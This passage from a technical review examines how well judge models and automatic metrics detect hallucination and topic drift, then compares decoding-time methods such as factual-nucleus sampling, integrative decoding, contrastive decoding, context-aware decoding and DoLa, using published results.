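Judge models are cheaper, but their scores depend heavily on their instructions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) altered the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B as it played economic games and had a judge model rate the coherence of its answers from 0 to 100. Their prompt reserves 100 for an answer that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", but also allows a "completely incorrect" answer to score 100 if it is coherent. One judge could therefore give a fluent but false answer a lower score while another gave it 100. The prompt also describes an answer worth 50 as rambling, so topic drift could lower the score too.

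When a study tests whether a method reduces hallucination without harming coherence, the coherence score may rise simply because the method removes false statements, and this could hide some damage to the writing. Severe damage still lowers the score. It fell when Sun and Zhang changed the activations strongly, and some answers then switched between English and Chinese. Tone can also mislead a judge. In one game, ratings for altruism tripled, while the amount of money the model offered rose by only 50%.

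A prompt that asks a model to judge whether an answer stays on topic can be too lenient. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score answers 0 if they were completely irrelevant and 1 if they touched on "some of the topics" in the question. The reply that moves from honeybees to the Manchester railway would get the full score.

Recent checks of judge models against people have had mixed results. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human consensus on topic for 97 of 100 texts, but on fluency for only 73. Two of the researchers annotated the texts by marking whether they agreed with the judge's label, which may have raised these figures. They agreed with each other on topic 95% of the time, but the chance-corrected coefficient was only 0.43. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement, probably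 because most texts fell into one category.

Agreement was lower for conversations. *T1-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.457 between a judge model's coherence ratings and people's ratings of 60 conversations. *SimXAI* (2026) reported over 80% agreement on whether an answer was coherent in context. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a model labelled each turn of a conversation, and its labels agreed well with human labels overall (chance-corrected agreement of 0.70). The labels for drift from the session's goal were less reliable, so the study treated its drift results as exploratory.

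Automatic text scores have a weaker record. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, found that studies often report an inconsistent correlation with human judgement, or none. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the strongest correlation between an automatic score and human ratings of fidelity was 0.31 in the wrong direction, so texts with higher similarity scores tended to get worse ratings.

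### Which failures each measure detects

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested several measures on the same damaged texts. They took 500 human-written passages and made a separate version for each kind of damage. To create topic drift, they had a language model replace up to three sentences with off-topic ones, for example by changing the virtues of "physical education" to those of "chess strategy". Other versions had shuffled words, repeated sentences or contradictions. A harmless paraphrase served as the control.

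The table shows how far each version moved from human text, in standard deviations of the variation between collections of human text. For MAUVE, the researchers used a related distance computed from the same clusters. A measure is useful for detecting a failure only if it responds more strongly to that failure than to the paraphrase.

| Measure | Topic drift | Shuffled words | Repetition | Contradiction | Harmless paraphrase |
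|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety (entropy) | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity | 1.8 | 46.9 | 62.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 embeddings | 18.9 | 1.1 | 56.5 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA embeddings | 2.4 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| MiniLM sentence embeddings | 4.9 | 0.4 | 18.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Judge model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.6 | 16.2 | 0.3 |

Perplexity and the ELECTRA version of MAUVE detected broken language and repetition but not topic drift. The MiniLM embeddings detected topic drift but barely changed when the words were out of order. Word variety detected neither failure. MAUVE with its default GPT-2 embeddings also missed both, and its score changed more for a harmless paraphrase than for either failure. Only the judge model detected all four kinds of damage in the table.

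Larger embedding models and CHORD, the researchers' own measure, also detected topic drift. CHORD compares the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B as it processes human and generated texts. CHORD scored 79.7 for topic drift and 6.0 for the paraphrase, but it compares collections of texts, so it can't identify which individual texts have drifted.

The judge model could detect only some kinds of drift, because it read the passages without a prompt and was instructed not to reward or penalise the topic. It could notice a sentence about chess in a passage about physical education, but it could not tell whether a passage entirely about chess answered the question.

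A measure can also agree with human rankings yet fail to detect topic drift. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared each measure with a human ranking of eight GPT-2 configurations, based on how much sense their text made. The correlation was 0.88 for perplexity and 0.93 for MAUVE with ELECTRA embeddings, although neither had detected topic drift in the edited passages. With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE's correlation was −0.19. The configurations differed in model size and decoding settings, so a measure could rank them well by detecting only repetition or broken language.

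## Restricting word choice, resampling and stopping early

The simplest forms of decoding-time control use only the model's own predictions. They limit which tokens the model can sample, choose among several drafts, or end the text sooner.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature changes how much more probable one token is than another, but not which of them ranks first. Dividing the softmax probabilities of tokens i and j gives

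pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((uᵢ − uⱼ) / T)

If token i has the higher logit, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, lowering T therefore favours the first-ranked city whether or not it is correct. A smaller top-p has the same limitation, since a value of 0.6 would leave only that city. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, treats a lower temperature as a way to make answers more repeatable, not to reduce hallucination.

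Large models make such errors too. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, examined the errors a 530-billion-parameter base model still made under greedy decoding. The model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

Some experiments make low temperatures look better than they are. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, took questions that five models had answered correctly at temperature 0 and asked each one ten times at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell steadily in every model, and two small Llama models lost over 60% of it in some tests. But accuracy could only fall, because the choice of questions meant it started at 100%. The experiment shows that randomness can make a model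 get a question wrong that it had answered correctly, but it doesn't measure how often randomness might correct a wrong answer.

The effects are smaller when a test includes all questions. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database, so it could also check the answers without a judge model. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points.

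Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was made up. On these questions, the results slightly favour temperature 0, although Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication in most models. The model made up the fewest answers at one of the higher temperatures in 48 of the 90 combinations. If temperature made no difference, this would happen in about 68, because three of the four temperatures tested were above 0.

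The clearer drawback of temperature 0 is endless repetition. With 128,000-token documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14.1% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. At temperature 0, a model can't leave a loop once the repeated phrase is the most probable continuation, whereas random sampling eventually breaks the loop.

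Two smaller tests also found little benefit from a low temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for factual alignment with a supplied context changed by 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, though Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents and averaged 2.48 detected hallucinations at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so the difference may be noise.

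There is less evidence about topic drift. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that a model simulating shoppers gave erratic and nonsensical replies above a temperature of 1.8, and notes that randomness at such settings can accumulate and lead to off-topic text. This supports avoiding extreme temperatures, but it doesn't show that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 keeps text on topic.

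### Narrowing the choice within a sentence

Lee and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of greedy decoding with the variety of nucleus sampling. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when many continuations could still be true. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers top-p as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

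pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

λ sets how fast top-p shrinks, and ω is its floor. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, top-p is 0.90 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 after each full stop.

Lee and colleagues tested this by having a base model with 1.3 billion parameters continue factual sentences. They counted names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article and used a classifier to find continuations that Wikipedia supported.

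| Decoding | Names not in the article | Supported continuations | Repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |

The method is a compromise between greedy decoding and ordinary nucleus sampling. It was no more accurate than greedy decoding, but at the same level of repetition it produced fewer wrong names than ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller p. Model size mattered more: with ordinary nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the 530-billion-parameter model had a name error rate of 33.3%, lower than the small model's rate with any of these settings.

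The name score also mixes two failures, because a true but off-topic name counts as an error. It is a poor measure of drift later in a text. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which proposed a rival method, points out that the test's code checks only the first sentence after the prompt. Other researchers have since tried different ways to adapt the cutoff. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) describe p-less sampling, which sets the cutoff from the whole probability distribution, so it needs no hand-tuned p.

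### Ending the text or replacing its sentences

If a model states its most reliable facts first, a developer can avoid many errors by ending the text sooner. Spataru and colleagues tested this on the 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B from which they had calculated their drift score. They compared several rules:

- **Drift point:** cut the text where the split between correct and incorrect facts is sharpest. This requires knowing which facts are correct, so it serves only as a reference.
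- **End token:** stop as soon as the special token that ends a text is among the ten most probable.
- **Consistency:** sample three more biographies of the same person, measure how poorly each sentence matches them, and stop when the mismatch is over 50% higher than for the first sentence.
- **Resampling:** write five versions of each sentence and keep the one that best matches the other biographies, excluding repeats.

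The last two columns of the table come from multiplying the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Method | Facts per text | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| End token in top ten | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Resampling | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
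| Resampling and consistency | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| One question to an external tool | 42.3 | 43.9% | 18.6 | 23.7 |
| Unlimited questions to the tool | 19.4 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 8.8 |

The end-token rule raised accuracy by almost 26 percentage points, mostly by shortening the biographies. It removed about 23 unsupported facts per biography, but also about 16 supported ones, leaving only a fifth of the correct information. Even cutting the text at the true drift point removed 58% of the correct facts. Resampling raised accuracy by only 9 points, but each biography had about two more supported facts and five or six fewer unsupported ones. It was the only method in the table that produced more correct information than the baseline.

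Which result is better depends on the penalty for an error. If a supported fact earns one point and an unsupported one loses a point, the baseline scores about −5, resampling alone 3, and resampling with the consistency rule 6. If the penalty is three points, every usable method in the table scores below zero, which is worse than writing nothing.

The researchers estimated that resampling to the end of the text took about 40 times as much computation as the baseline, while the end-token rule took less than the baseline because it produced less text. Using the probabilities the model gave its own tokens would take less computation than the consistency score, but across 4,516 sentences these probabilities had little correlation with accuracy. The consistency score had a correlation of −0.41, so sentences with a greater mismatch tended to be less accurate.

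The stopping threshold also affects the results. In one variant, the model stopped whenever the mismatch passed a fixed level, even in the first sentence. Accuracy rose to 88.7%, but 272 of the 500 biographies were empty, and the accuracy score excludes empty texts.

The external tool was Atlas, a question-answering model that retrieves documents. Allowing one question per biography made no real difference, and allowing unlimited questions gave lower accuracy than the consistency rule did for texts of similar length. Llama 2 sent Atlas many unnecessary questions and did not handle its mistakes. It was a base model that had learned to use Atlas from a single example in the prompt, so this failure doesn't apply to current assistants, which often make far fewer errors with web search.

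Spataru and colleagues also had the model write about 5,000 other Wikipedia subjects. Stopping when the end token became one of the five most likely tokens cut the average length from 223 tokens to 60. One measure of accuracy, the overlap between relations extracted from the text and from the real article, fell from 19.5 to 12.7, but another, agreement on answers to questions about the text, rose from 30.9 to 36.6. Resampling improved both, to 20.8 and 36.5, so its benefit extended beyond biographies.

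Stopping early removes everything after the cut, whether true or false. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a more selective method. The model first explores possible responses, then estimates how reliable each step is and includes only the reliable steps in its answer. The paper reports consistent gains in factual accuracy. A method like this could drop one doubtful claim from the middle of a text and keep the rest.

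### Favouring what several answers agree on

Resampling favoured sentences that matched the model's other drafts. Self-consistency applies the same idea to short answers. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

Voting picks the most common whole answer, roughly as greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so it also picks "Sydney" if the model ranks that city first. Voting can still beat greedy decoding when a model can reach the same answer through many wordings or lines of reasoning, because their probabilities add up. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that a larger majority is more trustworthy only if mistakes behave like random noise.

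When a model is sampled repeatedly, the answers often agree but are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Greater agreement was associated with greater accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found confident errors.

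Polling different models has a similar problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors and giving weaker models an equal vote each explain part of this gap. A system trained to weigh the models' answers may do better. On selected TruthfulQA questions, *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote chose a plausible falsehood 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best single model and 26.1% for a trained system.

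A vote needs answers that a program can match, which rules out most long texts. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, get around this by applying agreement to each token. The model first writes several drafts. It then receives one copy of the prompt per draft, each containing that draft and a request to answer again. At every step, the method adds up the log-probabilities from all the copies and picks the token with the highest total:

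next token = argmax over y of Σⱼ log P(y | prompt, draft j, prompt, text so far)

Suppose two of three drafts name Canberra and one names Sydney. The copies might give "Canberra" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and "Sydney" 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the products are 0.192 for "Canberra" and 0.028 for "Sydney". All the copies then continue from "Canberra", which has the higher product.

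Cheng and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. When the models listed five achievements of a computer scientist, the share of correct statements rose relative to greedy decoding from 26.6% to 42.0% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 16.2% to 17.3% for Llama 2 7B.

On LongFact, which asks for long descriptions, they measured the share of facts that were correct and the number of correct facts as a percentage of 128. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

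| Method | Correct, as a share of facts stated | Correct, as a share of 128 | Time per token, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0% | 70.7% | 1 |
| Model picks the most consistent draft | 89.7% | 71.8% | 9 |
| Model rewrites what the drafts share | 92.5% | 47.3% | 19 |
| Check each draft's facts against the other drafts, keep the best draft | 92.5% | 68.0% | 82 |
| Integrative decoding | 92.2% | 77.7% | 11 |

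Three of the methods reached about the same accuracy, but rewriting the shared content removed a third of the correct facts, while integrative decoding added some. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. The timings come from short TruthfulQA answers with four drafts. Integrative decoding used 16 drafts on LongFact, so it probably took longer there.

GPT-4-turbo also compared the coherence of answers to TruthfulQA questions generated with integrative and greedy decoding. Between 73% and 83% of the pairs were ties, depending on the model that generated the answers, and the rest split fairly evenly or favoured integrative decoding. These answers are about a sentence long, so the comparison can't show whether a long text stays coherent or on topic.

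More drafts helped integrative decoding, but they don't help every agreement method. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) selects an existing answer instead of writing a new one. As the number of sampled answers grew, its truthfulness on TruthfulQA stayed flat (0.445, 0.438 and 0.436), although its accuracy on short-answer tasks rose. Most of a model's answers may repeat the kind of misconception that TruthfulQA targets.

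A model can also abstain when its answers disagree, as in the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers at temperature 0, samples more answers at temperature 1, and abstains unless at least half of them support the first. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, though *Decoding Memories* (2025) made it up to three times as fast by reusing computation the samples share. It tested this for detecting hallucinations, not for improving answers.

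### Restricting words to the subject

None of these methods targets topic drift directly. *Idea-Gated Transformers* does, by adding a component, the "idea head", that predicts which tokens will appear somewhere in the next 20. Tokens that it considers unlikely then lose some of their score. If q is the predicted probability that a token will appear, the method adds

gate = max(α × ln(q + ε), β)

to that token's logit. α sets the strength, ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and β limits the penalty. The paper uses α = 0.5 and β = −2. A token with q = 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.35, which multiplies its weight by 0.71. At q = 0.01 the penalty would be 2.3, but the limit reduces it to 2, which multiplies the weight by 0.14.

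The gate works during decoding but relies on a trained idea head, so it is only partly decoding-time control. The idea head was trained on educational web text together with small adapters for Mistral-7B, a base model. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.78, compared with 8.08 for a version with only the adapters. Perplexity is a poor measure of topic drift. The gated model also had more trained weights, so the improvement may not come from the gate.

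The direct evidence on drift consists of two prompts, which replaced the numerical measure originally planned. On the bat prompt, which led the baseline to Batman, the gated model described bats as mammals. The other prompt began "The bank collapsed because the current flow was". The baseline ended with a remark about donating clothes, while the gated model continued with a run on deposits. Both prompts were chosen to provoke drift, and the paper shows one continuation from each model. These examples illustrate what the gate is meant to do but can't show how often it succeeds, so they are not enough to support the claim that it "virtually eliminates" drift.

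The paper also reports that the gate reduced the probability of "Batman" by 95%. With β at −2, the gate can reduce a single token's probability by at most 86%, so either "Batman" must have been split into several tokens or the 95% must have been measured with a different setting.

The gate also may not stop gradual drift, because the idea head makes a new prediction at every step from the text so far, and nothing ties that prediction to the original prompt. Once a reply about honeybees has mentioned Manchester, the idea head may predict words about cities, and the gate may then allow a mention of the railway. The paper found that a stronger gate (α = 0.5) increased the risk of repetition loops under greedy decoding and required a separate penalty on repeated tokens.

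## Subtracting a weaker prediction from a stronger one

Resampling and stricter cutoffs work only with the probabilities a model already gives its tokens. Contrastive methods compute a second, deliberately weaker prediction and subtract it from the first. The weaker prediction can come from a smaller model, from the same model run without its source document, or from one of the model's earlier layers. Researchers expect the weaker prediction to make the same mistakes more strongly, so subtracting it should lower a wrong token's score more than the right one's.

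Most of these methods are versions of one formula:

adjusted score = strong + α × (strong − weak)

The strength α is positive, and "strong" and "weak" are the scores the two predictions give a token. In the earlier example, where a model wrongly prefers Sydney to Canberra as Australia's capital, the result of the subtraction depends on what the weaker prediction gets wrong.

| | Sydney | Canberra |
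|---|---|---|
| Strong prediction | 2 | 1 |
| Weak prediction, case 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adjusted score at α = 2, case 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Weak prediction, case 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted score at α = 2, case 2 | **4** | 1 |

Subtraction helps only if the right token's score rises more than the wrong token's from the weaker prediction to the stronger one. This happens in case 1, where the stronger prediction reflects information about Canberra that the weaker one lacks, so subtraction corrects the error. In case 2, the stronger prediction mainly adds the popular misconception, and subtraction makes the error worse.

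### A large model minus a small one

Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022. They paired a large base model, the "expert", with a small one from the same family, the "amateur", because small models repeat themselves, drift and contradict themselves more often. Each candidate token gets the score

log p(expert) − log p(amateur)

and the method searches for a continuation with a high total. In their main example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and a good next word is the year "1961". The expert gives "1961" a probability of only 10%, and greedy decoding falls into repeating the place names. The amateur has an even stronger tendency to repeat them, so "1961" wins after the subtraction.

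Used alone, this score can be too high for implausible tokens and too low for obvious ones. The token "NetMessage" makes no sense in that text, and the expert gives it a probability of about 3 in a billion. But the amateur's probability is tens of thousands of times smaller, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score of any token, 10.6. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the two logarithms almost cancel and "orn" scores only 0.0006, lower than worse continuations.

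A plausibility threshold prevents both failures. The method considers a token only if

p(expert) ≥ 0.1 × the expert's highest probability for any token

"NetMessage" falls far below this limit. After "unic", the limit is about 9.9%, and all tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of only 1%, so "orn" is the only candidate left and its low score doesn't matter. When Li and colleagues removed the limit, the text became gibberish and its perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

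The tests of the full method covered news, Wikipedia articles and stories, with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-13B as the experts. When crowd workers judged which text stayed on topic, they preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. Across the six tests, 56–71% of these judgements favoured contrastive decoding and 20–32% favoured nucleus sampling. For fluency, the workers preferred contrastive decoding only 1.4 times as often as nucleus sampling.

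This result suggests that contrastive decoding reduces topic drift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction. Contrastive decoding searches for a high-scoring text, while nucleus sampling draws tokens at random. Li and colleagues also tried sampling from the contrastive scores instead of searching. For GPT-2 XL, raters judged the sampled text more coherent 42% of the time and the searched text more coherent 54% of the time. For OPT-13B, the figures were 37% and 47%. So some of the advantage over nucleus sampling probably came from avoiding random draws. The raters never compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding.

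Another part of the design targets drift more directly by giving the amateur only the last token of the prompt, so the subtraction should favour words that depend on the rest of it. However, raters were almost evenly split between this design and one that gave the amateur the whole prompt: 42% preferred the original, 40% preferred the change, and the rest saw no difference.

Text that stays on topic can still be inaccurate. Given an opening about the 1991 video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling drifted into an email about a singer. With contrastive decoding, it kept to the game but invented a level editor and called the game an expansion pack for *Sonic CD*, which came out two years later. Li and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. For summarisation, they found that subtracting a small summarisation model's predictions gave worse results than ordinary beam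 search.

### Contrastive search and the disagreement over scores

Contrastive search has a similar name but needs only one model and subtracts something else. For each of the few most probable tokens, it computes

(1 − α) × probability − α × greatest similarity to any earlier token

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the tokens. At α = 0.6, a token with a probability of 50% and a similarity of 0.9 scores −0.34, while one with a probability of 20% and a similarity of 0.5 scores −0.22 and wins. The penalty discourages repetition. Nothing in the formula refers specifically to the prompt, so any effect on topic drift is indirect.

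Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL. Four people read pairs of texts for 150 prompts and chose the one more likely to have been written by a human, based on coherence, fluency and informativeness. Each cell in the table lists the number for contrastive decoding first, then the one for contrastive search. The similarity scores come from Li and colleagues.

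| Measure (higher is better) | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | **92.2** / 84.1 | **91.5** / 78.0 | **93.2** / 84.7 |
| Similarity to the prompt | **0.69** / 0.62 | **0.69** / 0.59 | **0.64** / 0.48 |
| Average log-probability under another model | −2.16 / **−1.39** | −2.19 / **−1.56** | −2.09 / **−1.61** |
| Preferred by human raters | 29.5% / **68.5%** | 33.0% / **65.0%** | 32.0% / **67.0%** |

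People preferred contrastive search by about two to one, but contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE and similarity to the prompt. Su and Xu could not reproduce the earlier results for contrastive search, and they generated new texts. The similarity scores for contrastive search therefore come from different texts than the scores in the other rows.

Su and Xu call the log-probability score "coherence", the same name that Li and colleagues gave to similarity, but the two scores rank the methods in opposite orders. The log-probability score matches the human ratings here, yet greedy decoding scores best of all (−0.47 on news) despite producing extremely repetitive text. Whether one method is more "coherent" than the other therefore depends on the measure. The human preferences don't show which method drifts less either, because the raters gave one overall judgement. Su also co-invented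 contrastive search.

### With and without the source document

A model sometimes answers from memory even when a document in the prompt contradicts that answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, asked LLaMA how many football World Cups Argentina had won and gave it a text listing the wins of 1978, 1986 and 2022. The model still answered "Two", which was correct when its training text was written.

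Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the same model with and without the document at every step:

probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × logits with document − α × logits without document]

Suppose "Two" has a logit of 2.0 with the document and 3.0 without it, while "Three" has 1.5 with the document and 0.5 without it. At α = 0.5, "Two" gets 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 and "Three" gets 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0. The document had already moved the model toward "Three", and the formula increases that shift enough to change the answer from "Two" to "Three".

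Shi and colleagues first tested the method on news summaries. One article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. The summary produced by ordinary decoding described him as a "Westminister actor" and gave his age as 82, neither of which was in the article, while the one produced by context-aware decoding contained only reported facts. With LLaMA-30B, a base model, the average score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one of the two news datasets. With the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B, it rose only from 90.4 to 93.1.

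The summaries were generated with nucleus sampling at a top-p of 0.9, so part of the gain may have come from less random sampling. Where the model without the document has no preference among the candidates, the second term of the formula cancels out and the first multiplies every logit by 1.5, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.67. A comparison with greedy decoding would have shown how much of the gain came from using the document.

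Their question-answering tests did use greedy decoding. In one, the researchers replaced the answer in each document with a random name or other entity and counted the model's answer as correct if it matched the altered document. In another, the prompt asked for a proverb with an unusual last word, such as "Better late than early".

| Correct answers | LLaMA-30B | With context-aware decoding | FLAN-T5 11B | With context-aware decoding |
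|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 23.8% | 34.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| Altered documents | 9.6% | 37.7% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Unusual proverbs | 25.8% | 50.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The gains were large for the base model and small for the instruction-tuned one, which usually followed the text already. On the original documents, FLAN-T5 got slightly worse, but it had been trained on those questions, so this result may not generalise.

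In the test with altered documents, the answer scored as correct is usually false, because the researchers planted errors in the documents. The method reduced unfaithful statements by making the model repeat those errors.

### When the document should not change the answer

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, studied how the method can do harm. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Ministral 3 (8 billion) with greedy decoding. For one set of questions, the model already knew the answer, and the document either restated it or gave related but misleading details. For another, the model answered correctly only when given the document.

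Context-aware decoding sometimes replaced a correct answer even when the document supported that answer. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The document named Michael Gambon, and the model gave that answer with or without the document. Context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor. The cause may resemble the "unicorn" problem, since the document can hardly raise the score of a right answer that is already very likely without it, while an unlikely wrong answer has more room to gain.

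The subtraction also damaged answers that depended on the document. Without the document, a model gave a wrong name when asked who voiced the T. rex in *The Good Dinosaur*. Given a document about Sam Elliott, it gave the right name with ordinary decoding, but "Woody Harrelson" with context-aware decoding and with two later variants that adjust α at each step.

Tao and Agrawal proposed a method that chooses between three options at each token:

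1. If the predictions with and without the document are similar, and the model without it clearly prefers one token, use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the model with the document clearly prefers one token, use that prediction.
3. Use a contrastive method only if neither condition holds.

They found that the third option was rarely needed. Most of the benefit came from deciding whether to use the document at all.

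Tao and Agrawal's selection of questions favours this conclusion. The first set contains only questions the model answers correctly without the document, and the second only those it answers correctly with the document under ordinary decoding. In these tests, context-aware decoding could therefore lose correct answers but could not outperform the better of the two ordinary methods. The tests show that it can do harm, but not that it harms more often than it helps. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost correct answers under ordinary decoding when given an unhelpful document. Tao and Agrawal couldn't try contrastive methods on these models because OpenAI's service does not provide the logits.

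### A late layer minus an early one

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes both predictions from a single run of one model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces logits. The logit lens, described earlier, shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. When LLaMA was asked for the capital of Washington State, it gave "Seattle" a similar probability throughout its later layers, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", kept rising. Subtracting an early layer's prediction from the last layer's should therefore favour "Olympia".

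At each token, DoLa works in four steps:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities at the last layer and at a set of earlier layers.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, using a standard measure of difference (the Jensen-Shannon divergence).
3. Exclude tokens whose probability at the last layer is less than a tenth of the highest one.
4. Give each remaining token the score log p(last layer) − log p(chosen layer).

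The method needs no second model, and generation took only 1–8% longer.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA base models with TruthfulQA, using a fine-tuned GPT-3 as the judge. When the models wrote their own answers, DoLa raised the share that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8% for the smallest model, LLaMA-7B. They also tested contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur. The judge counts "I have no comment" as true, so the table separates false answers from refusals. The last column shows false answers as a share of the questions the model did not refuse.

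| Model | Decoding | True and informative | "I have no comment" | False, of all questions | False, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 26.9% | 2.9% | 69.6% | 72% |
| | DoLa | 40.8% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 58% |
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary | 32.4% | 6.7% | 61.2% | 66% |
| | Contrastive | 44.4% | 20.3% | 44.7% | 56% |
| | DoLa | 44.6% | 2.1% | 51.2% | 52% |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary | 31.7% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 61% |
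| | Contrastive | 36.7% | 62.7% | 18.5% | 50% |
| | DoLa | 49.1% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 47% |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 19.1% | 49.8% | 62% |
| | Contrastive | 43.4% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 45% |
| | DoLa | 49.2% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 48% |

Contrastive decoding produced the fewest false answers, largely because it refused to answer so often. The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger models followed this instruction better than the amateur model did. Subtracting the amateur's predictions would then have amplified refusal rather than factual knowledge.

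DoLa had the opposite effect on refusals. It raised LLaMA-33B's combined score by 17 percentage points, but the model also gave more false answers because it attempted nearly every question. For example, ordinary decoding produced a refusal to a question about the effects of red shoes, while DoLa produced the claim that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false. Still, a smaller share of attempted answers was false with DoLa at every model size, so the drop in refusals doesn't explain the whole gain.

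### The replication of DoLa

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten base models from seven families. They used only multiple-choice tests because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 judge for written answers. They also found an error in how the original DoLa study had scored its multiple-choice results.

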